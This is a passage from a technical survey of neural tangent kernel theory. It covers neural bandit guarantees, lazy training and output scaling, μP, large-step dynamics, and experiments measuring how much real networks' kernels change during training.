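The same 2020 experiments included a version of NeuralUCB that replaces the network with its linearisation at the initial weights. Its regret bound is comparable to NeuralUCB's, and its features are fixed by design, so it needs no proof that training leaves them unchanged. NeuralUCB still had lower regret. The kernel guarantee cannot explain this advantage, because any departure from the linearised network counts as an error in the analysis.

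### Logistic, preference-based and ensemble methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these guarantees to other kinds of feedback and exploration. Bae and Lee study rewards of 0 or 1, such as clicks, where the probability of a 1 is the logistic function of h(x). The logistic function is almost flat when the probability is close to 0 or 1, which makes h hard to estimate. They measure this difficulty by κ, where 1/κ is the smallest possible slope. If probabilities can be as low as 1%, κ is about 100. Earlier work had a regret bound of order κd̃√T. One of Bae and Lee's algorithms reduces this to d̃√(κT), and a second has a bound with leading term d̃√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the average slope at the best options.

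Their theorems do not cover the networks they ran, partly because those networks are too narrow. The main synthetic experiments also use only 2,500 feature vectors for 10,000 options (2,000 rounds of five), so contexts recur and the full kernel matrix is singular, which violates the assumption λ₀ > 0. A further experiment violates it again by reusing just 10 or 50 vectors to lower the effective dimension. Restricting the matrix to distinct contexts would fix the definition, but the networks would still be too narrow. Their second algorithm had the lowest regret in all these settings, which supports the method but does not show that the kernel assumptions hold.

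Preference-based bandits, also called dueling bandits, choose two options and observe only which one a person prefers. The probability that the person prefers a given option is the logistic function of its value of h minus the other option's value. Bae and Lee explain that their analysis extends to this case, with the same improvement from κ to √κ.

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds answers that arrive late or never. If an answer arrives within the waiting period with probability 0.8, the method counts a 1 that arrives in time as 1.25 and a missing answer as 0. This makes the average correct once the waiting period is over. The bonus for the second option uses the difference between the two options' gradients at the initial weights.

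Their neural guarantee again assumes H ⪰ λ₀I and relies on the kernel regime, so it does not apply to a network whose features change. One intended use is choosing prompts for language models. The same candidate prompts would normally appear in many rounds, so here too H needs to be built from distinct contexts.

Sun and colleagues replace the bonus with ensemble sampling. Their algorithm keeps several networks and trains each one on the observed rewards plus its own random noise. In every round it picks one network at random and chooses the option for which that network predicts the highest reward. It never stores or inverts Z.

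Of the three papers in the table, the ensemble sampling paper comes closest to satisfying the assumption on H. Its experiments use 50 fixed options and a network with 820 parameters, so the empirical kernel matrix can be positive definite. But the network's width of 20 is far too small for the theorem. The added noise is also too small, with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the theorem requires at least about 1.7 in this setting. The experiments therefore test the idea of ensemble sampling but not the algorithm with the guarantee.

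### Choosing training data for a language model

*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a neural bandit to the training of language models. The language model writes several answers, or rollouts, to each mathematical problem, and a program checks them. A small network, the scheduler, then selects the rollouts for the next update. Its input is ten numbers per rollout, including the rollout's reward, length and age, and the entropy of the language model's predictions. The scheduler's own reward is the change in the language model's average score from one batch to the next, with a penalty for rising entropy.

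The regret bound has the same form as NeuralUCB's, √T(d̃ + S√d̃), with M candidate rollouts per round in place of K options. The regret for each choice is relative to the best rollout for the current language model, not to the best sequence of choices over the whole training run.

The theorem covers a simplified scheduler that selects one rollout per round and observes its effect. The scheduler in the experiments selects many at once and divides their joint effect among them according to each rollout's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with others for the same problem. The theorem also needs λ₀ > 0 and a small d̃. Lu and colleagues point out that d̃ can stay bounded if the features have a low-dimensional structure. If the features filled a sphere in ten dimensions, d̃ would grow roughly like (TM)^0.9 and the bound would exceed T.

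In practice, the scheduler raised benchmark scores by 2% to 9% over the same training method without it, averaged over three sizes of Qwen3 model. One version also halved the time spent on policy updates. Selecting rollouts at random lowered the scores, so the gains came from the scheduler's choices, but the regret theorem does not explain why those choices were good.

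## Choosing the output scale that allows or prevents feature learning

The guarantees so far all rely on a wide network staying close to its linearisation, but width alone doesn't ensure this. Multiplying the output by a large constant puts a network of almost any width into the kernel regime. Dividing the output by the width m instead of √m lets even an infinitely wide network learn features.

### Multiplying the output by a constant

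Let the network be f = αh, where α is a fixed number and h starts at zero for every input. (Subtracting the initial output from any network achieves this.) If the weights move from θ₀ by a small amount Δ, the output becomes

αh(θ₀ + Δ) = α∇h·Δ + (α/2) Δᵀ∇²h Δ + …

The weight change Δ only has to be of order 1/α to reach targets of order 1. The linear term is then of order 1, while the quadratic term, which the linearised network leaves out, is of order 1/α. With a large α, the network can therefore fit the data through small weight changes, before its gradients have changed much. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training and argued that it comes more from the choice of scale, which is often implicit, than from overparameterisation.

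The effect of α can be calculated exactly for a single hidden unit with output f = α(aw − 1) on the input x = 1. The target is 1, and both weights start at 1. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal and stops when aw = 1 + 1/α. The kernel is α²(a² + w²), so training multiplies it by 1 + 1/α. It grows by a factor of 11 when α = 0.1, doubles when α = 1, and grows by 3% when α = 30.

Chizat and colleagues also derive a quantity that one can compute before training,

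|f − y| · |∇²h| / (α|∇h|²).

The laziness criterion compares how fast the gradients change with how fast the loss falls. Training is lazy when this ratio is far below 1. In the example it is 1/(2α), where α is the factor multiplying the model's output. For smooth models whose output starts at zero, "On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" proves that over a fixed training period the weights move by at most order 1/α and the output stays within order 1/α of the linearised model's. With squared loss and a positive definite initial kernel matrix, the same bounds hold however long training lasts. Time here means elapsed training time multiplied by α², because multiplying the output by α multiplies the kernel by α² and speeds up training by the same factor.

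This argument doesn't require the model to be a neural network or to have enough parameters to fit the data. With too few parameters, lazy training still converges, but possibly to a local minimum when better weights lie further away.

Larger initial weights have a similar effect. In a bias-free ReLU network with L hidden layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^(L+1), so doubling the weights in a network with three hidden layers multiplies the output by 16. A small output factor has the opposite effect, which is why the equivalence theorem of Arora and colleagues requires a larger width as its output factor shrinks.

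### The same network with two output scales

Simon and colleagues reproduced a teacher-student experiment in 2026 that makes the difference visible. The teacher is a ReLU network with three hidden neurons and two-dimensional inputs, and its outputs are the targets. The student has 200 hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = (α/m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x).

With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew a lot and gathered around the three directions of the teacher's neurons. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The average of aᵣσ(wᵣ·x) has to reach ten times the target when α = 0.1, which is impossible unless the weights grow, but only a thirtieth of the target when α = 30.

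The usual factor √(2/m) corresponds to α = √(2m), which is 20 for a student of this width with unit-variance weights. A network in the NTK parameterisation is therefore close to the lazy case.

The two-dimensional pictures don't show whether the weights' movement lowers the test error. In the original experiments, from before 2020, Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights instead of α. With 100-dimensional inputs and a three-neuron teacher, the test error rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at the linearised network's error. The convolutional networks they tested also became less accurate as they became lazy, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods. A later section discusses how much feature learning can reduce the amount of data needed.

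### Counting how far each neuron moves

Now let the scale depend on the width. Take

f(x) = m^(−p) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x)

with unit-variance weights, where p = ½ is the NTK parameterisation without its factor √2. Three orders of magnitude decide what happens.

1. The gradient with respect to one neuron's weights is of order m^(−p).
2. The kernel adds up m squared gradients, so it is of order m^(1−2p). A gradient step changes the output by a constant if the step size is of order m^(2p−1).
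3. In such a step each neuron moves by the step size times its gradient, which is of order m^(p−1).

For a width of 10,000 this gives:

| p | Initial output | Step size | Movement of one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| ¾ | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |

With p = ½, the neurons' movement during training vanishes as the width m grows, while with p = 1 it stays constant. Such small movements can still change the output at p = ½ because training coordinates them. Their contributions add up in proportion to m, while the random contributions at the start partly cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √m.

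If every neuron starts like the single unit above, with both weights at 1 and the initial output subtracted, the network behaves like that unit with α = m^(1−p). Training then multiplies the kernel by 1 + m^(p−1), which is a 1% increase for p = ½ at a width of 10,000 and a doubling for p = 1 at any width.

Training becomes lazy at large width m for every p below 1, including p = ½. For random weights whose initial output averages zero, Chizat and colleagues bound their laziness measure by order m^(−1/2) + m^(p−1), which vanishes as m increases if p is below 1. If p is above 1, a step that changes the output by a constant amount makes the hidden activations grow without limit as the width increases, and a step small enough to prevent this hardly changes the output. So p = 1 is the only exponent at which the changes in both the output and the hidden neurons neither vanish nor grow without limit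 as the width increases.

### The mean-field limit

At p = 1 the output is the average of aσ(w·x) over all neurons. With a step size proportional to m, every neuron obeys

dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) a 1ᵢ xᵢ,  da/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ(w·xᵢ),

where 1ᵢ is 1 if the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The neurons affect one another only through the training errors. As m grows, one can therefore replace the list of neurons by a probability distribution over (a, w), and a partial differential equation describes how this distribution moves. This is the mean-field limit, which several groups derived in 2018.

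In this limit, the predictions still obey du/dt = −H(t)(u − y), where H(t) is the kernel. Apart from a factor of 2, H(t) is the average over hidden units from the opening section, taken over the neurons' current distribution. As in the kernel regime, it doesn't depend on the random draw of the weights, but here it changes as the neurons move.

This makes the analysis much harder, because a lower bound on the initial eigenvalues no longer controls the rest of training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that training in the mean-field limit can reach a global minimum if the initial neurons are diverse enough. Favero notes that test error is still difficult to analyse in this regime, and that results usually need stronger assumptions about the data.

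### Deep networks and μP

In a deep network, the effect of the extra factor depends on where it is placed. If the input to every layer is divided by m instead of √m, the sum of m random terms entering a neuron is only of order 1/√m. The signal shrinks by this factor at each layer, so in the limit all hidden layers after the first start at zero. With ordinary step sizes, they can stay at zero during training. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that, with suitable step sizes, such a network can learn features in every layer from the first gradient step.

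The maximal update parameterisation, μP, avoids the problem by changing only the last layer. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) defines it by a list of exponents for each layer. This is equivalent to taking the NTK parameterisation, dividing the output by a further √m and multiplying the step size by m.

Between two hidden layers of width m, the gradient that reaches each neuron is of order 1/m because the output is smaller. Multiplying this by the step size m and the layer's factor 1/√m gives a change of about 1/√m in each entry of the weight matrix. At a width of 10,000, this is 0.01, compared with an initial size of 1. But the m changes that feed into one neuron are aligned with the activations they multiply, so they add up to a change of order 1 in that neuron. Small changes in individual weights are therefore not evidence that a deep network is in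 the kernel regime. In the NTK parameterisation, each entry changes by only 1/m, and each neuron by 1/√m.

"Maximal" means that every layer changes as much as it can without the activations growing with width. The table compares the settings that Yang and Hu analyse, leaving out constants.

| Setting | Size of output weights | Largest stable step size | Initial output | Change in a last-layer neuron | Infinite-width limit |
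|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK parameterisation | 1/√m | 1 | 1 | 1/√m | kernel |
| Standard parameterisation | 1/√m | 1/m | 1 | at most 1/√m | kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 1/m | m | 1/√m | 1 | features |
| μP | 1/m | 1 | 1/√m | 1 | features |

The size of the output weights includes any fixed factor that multiplies them. The step sizes can't be compared directly between rows because the settings place these factors differently.

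The standard parameterisation, the default in common software, has no factors in front of the weights and starts them at a size of about 1/√m. At a fixed step size it becomes unstable as the width m grows, and reducing the step size in proportion to 1/m leads to a kernel limit. With one hidden layer, that kernel lacks the hidden weights' contribution, because those weights change too little to affect the output. Yang and Hu confirmed on CIFAR-10, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers, that the largest usable step size fell in proportion to 1/m in the standard parameterisation and stayed the same in μP.

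They also proved that these examples cover every kind of limit for stable and nontrivial scalings in which the initial weights, the factors in front of them and the step size are powers of the width. A scaling is stable if activations and outputs don't blow up, and nontrivial if the output changes during training. In the infinite-width limit of every such scaling, either the last hidden layer's activations change or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. So no such limit adds a small correction to the kernel equation while the features stay fixed. All the feature-learning limits also start with an output of exactly zero.

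The theorem assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation function is smoother than ReLU. It classifies infinite-width limits rather than finite networks, and a network of ordinary width in the standard parameterisation does learn features.

In practice, μP is mostly used to choose step sizes. Since every layer changes by a similar amount at any width, a step size that works for a narrow network should also work for a wide one. Lavie and colleagues summarise the rules for AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's steps. Under these rules, going from width 500 to 5,000 means dividing the hidden layers' step size and initial variance by 10, dividing the output by 10, and leaving the first layer's settings unchanged. A width of about 500 is often enough for the small network. The transferred values are not always the best for the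 large network, but larger networks consistently perform better with them.

### Do networks in the kernel regime learn features?

Yang and Hu used Word2Vec to test how much performance is lost in the kernel limit. In this task, a network learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Their network had one hidden layer with a linear activation, and that layer's output served as the word's vector. They tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". The infinitely wide μP network was more accurate than finite networks, which approached its accuracy as they became wider. In the kernel limit, accuracy was close to zero. When they plotted the vectors for American cities and states, the two formed separate groups for the μP network but were scattered randomly for the kernel.

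St-Arnaud and colleagues argued in 2025 that this conclusion is too broad, because the change summed over all neurons doesn't vanish even if the change in each neuron does. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on the same text collection and found that the average length of the change in the last hidden layer was 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000.

Both sides can be right, because in the kernel regime the vector of activations changes by about the same amount at every width, but that amount is a smaller fraction of the vector's length in wider networks. At width 10,000, each neuron changes by about 0.01, so the whole vector changes by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. At width 1,000,000, each neuron changes by about 0.001, and the vector again changes by about 1. The vector's length is about √m at width m, so the relative change falls from 1% to 0.1%. In μP, each neuron changes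 by about 1, so the relative change is of order 1 at every width.

Yang and Hu define feature learning by the change in a typical neuron, which is equivalent to the relative change in the hidden vector. St-Arnaud and colleagues use the absolute change. The difference between absolute and relative change also explains their theorem that the inner product of two inputs' hidden vectors changes during training. This inner product grows in proportion to the width m, while its change stays of order 1. Dividing the inner product by m gives the covariance that enters the kernel, and the change in this covariance vanishes as m grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues also discuss networks whose last hidden layer keeps a finite width while the other layers become infinitely wide. In that case, even the change in a single neuron doesn't vanish.

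For word vectors, the relative change is what matters. Two random vectors with 10,000 entries of size 1 are about 141 apart, so moving each by 1 hardly affects which words are close together. The network's output can still change by a constant, because its output weights pick out exactly the direction in which the neurons moved. This also explains how a network without feature learning can generalise at all, a question St-Arnaud and colleagues raise. Small coordinated changes are enough to fit a function, and the kernel determines which function.

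They also point out that the original experiment was a special case. Each word enters the network as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so all inputs are perpendicular, and a linear layer gives them unrelated random vectors. With ReLU, different words have correlated hidden vectors from the start, but the covariance recursion gives every pair the same correlation, which is 1/π or about 0.32 after one layer. Adding layers changes this number but still doesn't bring related words closer together than unrelated ones.

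The measurements don't fit the simple count very well. The largest change in any single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138 between the two widths, when it should have fallen by a factor of about 1.7. The length of the total change should have stayed the same, but it more than doubled. The two networks may have been at different stages of training. The experiment supports the claim that the total change doesn't vanish, but it doesn't show that individual neurons stay closer to their initial values as width grows.

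### What large steps do

A large step size can also take a network out of the kernel regime. With a fixed kernel, one gradient step of size η multiplies the error component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue, that component grows at every step and training diverges. In a real network, the growing error can change the kernel and stop the divergence.

A network with a linear activation shows how. Let f = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣwᵣ, with a single input x = 1 and target 0. The kernel is the single number λ = (1/m) Σᵣ (aᵣ² + wᵣ²). Working out one gradient step gives

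f → f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m),  λ → λ − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηλ).

Suppose m = 10,000, λ = 2 and f = 1 at the start. With η = 0.5, the error almost disappears in one step, and the kernel changes by less than 0.01%. With η = 1.5, ηλ is 3, so the output changes sign and roughly doubles in size at each step. After seven steps the output is about −57, and the loss has risen from 0.5 to about 1,600. By then f²/m is no longer small, and the kernel falls quickly to about 0.15. Training is stable there with η = 1.5, and the error goes to zero. If ηλ had started above 4, the kernel would have grown and training would have diverged.

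Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described such early loss spikes in 2020 and called them the catapult mechanism. The kernel changes only after the output keeps doubling until f² is comparable to the width m, so the number of steps this takes grows like log m. Yang and Hu point out that this doesn't contradict their classification, which assumes a fixed number of steps as the width grows.

Later in training, a similar balance can last for thousands of steps. It involves the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For squared loss and small errors, the sharpness nearly equals the largest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel matrix, because JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 using the full dataset at every step. As Simon and colleagues recount, the sharpness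 rose until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. With η = 0.02, it would level off near 100. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

A linearised network with squared loss can't do this, because its sharpness never changes. In a real network, sharpness tends to rise, but oscillations along the sharpest direction counteract this by pushing the weights towards regions where it is lower. Simon and colleagues describe recent work that models the weights' path, averaged over these oscillations, as gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness. Training with large steps may therefore move a finite network away from its initial kernel even where gradient flow would keep it close.

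### Equations for a kernel that evolves

If the kernel changes during training, du/dt = −H(t)(u − y) needs a second set of equations for H(t). In the derivation of the kernel recursion, each weight matrix contributed a product of two factors, one from the activations and one from the gradients. Both factors keep their initial values in the kernel regime but change in μP, where they also affect each other because the gradients change the weights that produce the activations.

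In 2022 Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived equations for these changing covariances in infinitely wide networks. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a large system with one typical member in an average environment. Here the typical member is a single neuron in each layer, and the covariances describe its environment. To solve the equations, one guesses the covariances, simulates many random copies of each typical neuron, recomputes the covariances from these copies, and repeats until the covariances stop changing.

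The drawback is that the equations need covariances between every pair of inputs at every pair of time steps, because the current weights are the initial weights plus all earlier updates. For 100 inputs and 100 time steps, that is 10⁸ numbers per layer, compared with 10⁴ for a fixed kernel matrix. The solution also depends on the targets, so one can't compute the kernel before training and reuse it for other targets.

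### Scaling the depth as well

Recent work extends these limits to very deep residual networks. Their activations stay bounded over L blocks only if one shrinks each block's contribution, and Simon and colleagues distinguish between dividing it by √L and dividing it by L. Dividing by √L keeps the sum of the blocks' random contributions at a constant size, so the activations follow a random path through the layers. Dividing by L makes the random contributions cancel out, so the activations change smoothly with depth. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, the two choices produce clearly different trained networks, and which limit is more relevant is not settled. The rules for AdamW that Lavie and colleagues list use 1/L.

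Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, study the factor 1/√L, combined with μP for the width. They train on one example at a time. Let t, between 0 and 1, be the position in the network, and let H be the activation of a typical neuron. After k training steps it obeys

dH⁽ᵏ⁾ = −η Σᵢ χᵢ C(i, k) G⁽ⁱ⁾ dt + dB⁽ᵏ⁾,  i = 0, …, k − 1.

Here χᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at step i, and G⁽ⁱ⁾ is the gradient signal the neuron received at that step. C(i, k) is the covariance between the layer's activations at steps i and k, and B⁽ᵏ⁾ is random noise from the initial weights. An earlier example therefore shifts the current activations in proportion to how similar the network's representations of the two examples are. These similarities change with every step, unlike in the kernel regime, where they are fixed. A similar equation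 describes the gradients.

The main difficulty was that backpropagation uses the same weights as the forward pass. The derivation of the kernel recursion replaced the weights in the backward pass with a fresh random copy, but Yao and colleagues show that this replacement stops being valid after a single training step, even at infinite width. Under the 1/√L scaling, however, the extra term in each layer is of order 1/L², so its sum over all L layers is of order 1/L and disappears in very deep networks.

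They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128, comparing ordinary training with a version whose backward pass started from an independent copy of the weights. The two loss curves nearly coincided with the 1/√L scaling, even at moderate depths. The curves stayed apart in plain networks and in residual networks without that scaling.

The theorem assumes that the covariance matrices stay positive definite throughout training, much as the kernel analysis assumes a positive λ₀. It covers single-layer blocks and a fixed number of steps, and it takes the width to infinity before the depth. It describes how the network changes but, unlike the convergence proofs for the kernel regime, does not show that the training error reaches zero.

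## Measuring whether a real network stays near its kernel

The theorems and scaling rules so far concern very wide networks, usually trained with small steps. One can test whether an ordinary network behaves like its kernel by computing its empirical kernel several times during training and training the linearised network alongside it. The results of such experiments have varied with the architecture, the width, the amount of data and the step size.

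### A test in six steps

1. Choose a fixed sample of inputs, for example 500 training inputs and 500 new ones, with equal numbers from each class.

2. Compute the empirical kernel matrix H(0) at the initial weights and H(t) at several later times. Take more measurements in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), when the kernel often changes fastest.

3. Compare H(t) with H(0). The relative change is |H(t) − H(0)|/|H(0)|, where |H| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The kernel distance, which Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues used in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), ignores the overall size of the two matrices. It is 1 − ⟨H(0), H(t)⟩/(|H(0)||H(t)|), where ⟨·,·⟩ adds up the products of matching entries.

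4. Compute the alignment with the labels, yᵀHy/(|y|²|H|), and the effective rank, exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. The effective rank is n if all n eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is above zero.

5. Train the linearised network from the same initial weights, with the same step size and the same order of batches. Compare the two networks' predictions on new inputs, since their accuracies can agree while their predictions differ.

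6. Repeat the test at several widths and output scales. In the kernel regime, the change in the kernel and the gap between the predictions both shrink as the width or the output factor α grows. This trend is more informative than any single value, because no fixed threshold separates the two regimes.

### What each measure can miss

This example reuses the two inputs at 60 degrees, with labels 1 and −1 and the one-hidden-layer kernel. The table shows how three possible changes in the kernel matrix affect the measures. The trace ratio is the relative growth in the sum of the diagonal entries.

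| Change in training | Relative change | Kernel distance | Trace ratio | Effective rank | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| Every entry doubles | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| The off-diagonal entry falls to zero | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| The off-diagonal entry changes sign | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.94 |

A kernel that grows without changing shape gives the largest relative change in the table but has the least effect on what the network learns. If all kernel values, including those for new inputs, grow by the same factor, the predictions follow the same path, only faster. The factor also cancels in the kernel predictor. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, can shrink the kernel. In a bias-free ReLU network with three hidden layers, shrinking all the weights by 10% multiplies the kernel by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, without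 changing its shape.

When the off-diagonal entry changes sign, the network goes from learning the average of the labels faster to learning their difference faster. The trace and the effective rank don't show this change because they depend only on the eigenvalues, not the eigenvectors.

On larger samples, the kernel distance can stay small even when training changes the kernel substantially, because one large eigenvalue dominates it. For 1,000 nearly perpendicular inputs and one hidden layer, the kernel matrix has an eigenvalue of about 320 for the vector whose entries are all equal, and its other 999 eigenvalues are about 1.7. If training raised one of these smaller eigenvalues from 1.7 to 80, the network would learn the corresponding component almost 50 times faster, but the kernel distance would be only about 0.03. Subtracting the row and column means from both matrices before comparing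 them avoids this problem by removing the direction with the large eigenvalue.

Alignment on the training inputs can rise simply because the network is memorising their labels, so one should check that it also rises on new inputs before concluding that the network has learned something general about the task.

### What the test costs

Storing gradients takes the most resources. ResNet20, a small residual network for images, has about 270,000 parameters. With 1,000 images and ten outputs, its 10,000 gradients take up 11 gigabytes in single precision. Using one output instead of ten reduces this to about 1 gigabyte. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracked the kernels of a small fully connected network, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. Memory limited its experiments, which used 40-gigabyte GPUs and about 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes.

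For a language model with 7 billion parameters, a single gradient takes 28 gigabytes. Instead of storing full gradients, one can store only their projections onto the same 10,000 random directions and estimate each inner product from those, with an error of about 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. Language models also have tens of thousands of outputs, so it is easier to use one number per text, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

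The limiting kernel can take much longer to compute than the empirical kernel on a sample. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) report in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that the exact kernel of a convolutional network with pooling took about 1,200 GPU hours for all of CIFAR-10. The limiting kernel also can't show on its own whether a real network stays near its kernel, because it is the same for every network of a given architecture, whatever happens in training.

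### Wide networks beside their linearisations

In 2019 Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and measured the relative change in the kernel at different widths m. Their theorem bounds this change by order 1/√m, but the measured change was closer to 1/m.

For one hidden layer, the random signs of the initial weights explain the faster rate. Each unit's weights move by about 1/√m, which changes the unit's contribution to the kernel by a similar amount. The direction of that change depends on the signs of the unit's weights, so averaging over m units cancels most of it and leaves about 1/m. In the earlier example, every unit started with both weights at 1, so nothing cancelled and the kernel changed by 1/√m.

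The initial kernel of a finite network differs from the limiting kernel by order 1/√m, which at large widths is more than the kernel changes during training. A network can therefore stay close to its initial kernel while differing noticeably from the infinite-width prediction. This explains why the initial empirical kernel predicted training more accurately than the limiting kernel did in another 2019 experiment, which used a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units and 256 images from two classes.

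Lee and colleagues also compared a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer with its linearisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the two behaved similarly throughout training. These experiments used wide networks and small step sizes. The mismatch grew with dataset size and shrank with width. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the outputs can keep growing, and the network and its linearisation could drift much further apart late in training.

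Arora and colleagues wrote in the same year that linearisation can reduce accuracy by 5 percentage points, even when the task is only to tell aeroplanes from cars. Their evidence was the comparison, described earlier, of exact convolutional kernels with those of narrow random networks, which included no trained network. The loss therefore comes from random error in the initial kernel. It doesn't measure how far training departs from linearity, so it doesn't contradict the results above.

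### Separating randomness from nonlinear training

The 2020 study by Lee and colleagues lets us separate these effects. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with small steps and also averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different random initial weights. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional ones had eight layers with 512 channels. The table gives accuracies in the NTK parameterisation, rounded to whole percentages.

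| Architecture | One network | One linearised network | Average of networks | Average of linearised networks | Exact kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 49 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61 | 56 | 71 | 65 | 67 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81 | about 70 | 85 | – | 77 |

The single fully connected network is 12 points less accurate than the exact kernel, but averaging removes the gap for both the full and the linearised networks. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the random initial weights. For convolutional networks without pooling, the averaged full networks are 6 points more accurate than the averaged linearised ones, so some of the full networks' accuracy comes from nonlinear training.

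The 11-point gap between the single networks with pooling is harder to interpret. Pooling spreads the kernel's eigenvalues over a much wider range, which slows the linearised network's training by a factor of about 1,000. After more than 10 million steps, it classified fewer than 90% of its training images correctly, so part of the gap may reflect unfinished training. The exact kernel doesn't have this problem, and it was 8 points less accurate than the averaged networks. That is better evidence that letting features change during training helps.

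These comparisons used step sizes below the threshold at which linearised training becomes unstable. Larger steps raised accuracy by one to two points for the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks with pooling. Weight decay also improved accuracy by one to two points for every architecture. Unlike the ridge penalty, it doesn't pull the weights towards their initial values, so it can make even a very wide network stop matching its kernel.

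### When the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues studied when the kernel changes during training, using ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then at a slower, steady rate. The slowdown also occurred with a constant step size, so the usual reduction of the step size later in training does not explain it.

They then trained the full network for some number of epochs, linearised it at the weights it had reached, and trained only the linearised network from there. Linearising at the random initial weights corresponds to ordinary NTK training. Compared with that, waiting three or four epochs before linearising reduced the final error by at least two thirds. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same accuracy as full training.

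ResNet20 has only 16 to 64 channels per layer, far fewer than the residual network that stayed close to its linearisation in 2019, and it was trained with larger steps. To separate the effects of width and step size, Fort and colleagues repeated the second stage of training using the full network and very small steps. The full network still clearly outperformed the linearised one when they switched during the first few epochs, but the difference disappeared when they switched later. Large steps alone therefore do not explain the early departure from the kernel.

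The results suggest that kernel analysis has a more limited use: it describes late training well, once the network has formed its kernel. That kernel depends on the training data, so one can't compute it before training or apply theorems about random initial weights to it.

### How error falls with more data

A network and a kernel can have the same accuracy at one training set size and still gain different amounts from more data. Suppose both have an error of 20% with 1,000 examples, and the network's error falls in proportion to n^(−0.3) while the kernel's falls in proportion to n^(−0.2), where n is the number of examples. With 100,000 examples the errors are about 5% and 8%, a difference that a comparison at 1,000 examples alone would miss.

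*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) made this comparison for networks, their infinite-width kernels and their empirical kernels computed at initialization and at several later stages of training. The networks' errors fell faster with more data than the errors of any of these kernels. So even a kernel taken partway through training doesn't fully explain how efficiently the network learns from examples. The close match that Fort and colleagues found after 30 epochs is consistent with this, because they compared accuracies at only one size of each dataset. The next section covers learning problems where such a gap can be proved.

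*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) concerns the limits of the NTK as a guide to practical networks. It draws on work about neural bandits, Bayesian optimisation and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. For such applications, the most useful test measures the quantity that the method uses. With NeuralUCB, for example, one can compute the exploration bonuses from the initial gradients and again from the current ones. If the two sets rank the options differently, the kernel guarantee doesn't describe the algorithm's choices, even if the network predicts rewards well.

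### At what width feature learning fades

In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the width at which networks in the standard parameterisation begin to behave like kernels. They trained three- and four-layer fully connected ReLU networks on 100 images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the point of lowest test loss, they computed the kernel on 128 test images and measured its trace ratio and effective rank. They averaged each result over 20 random initialisations.

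In wide networks, the trace ratio fell as m^(−0.8) for three layers and m^(−0.7) for four, so doubling the width reduced the kernel's relative growth by about 40%. The effective rank rose with width and then levelled off, in most cases at about the width where the trace ratio began to fall, roughly 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this width as the maximum for feature-driven learning. In the three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the effective rank levelled off at a clearly smaller width than where the trace ratio began to fall, so the transition doesn't always have a single width.

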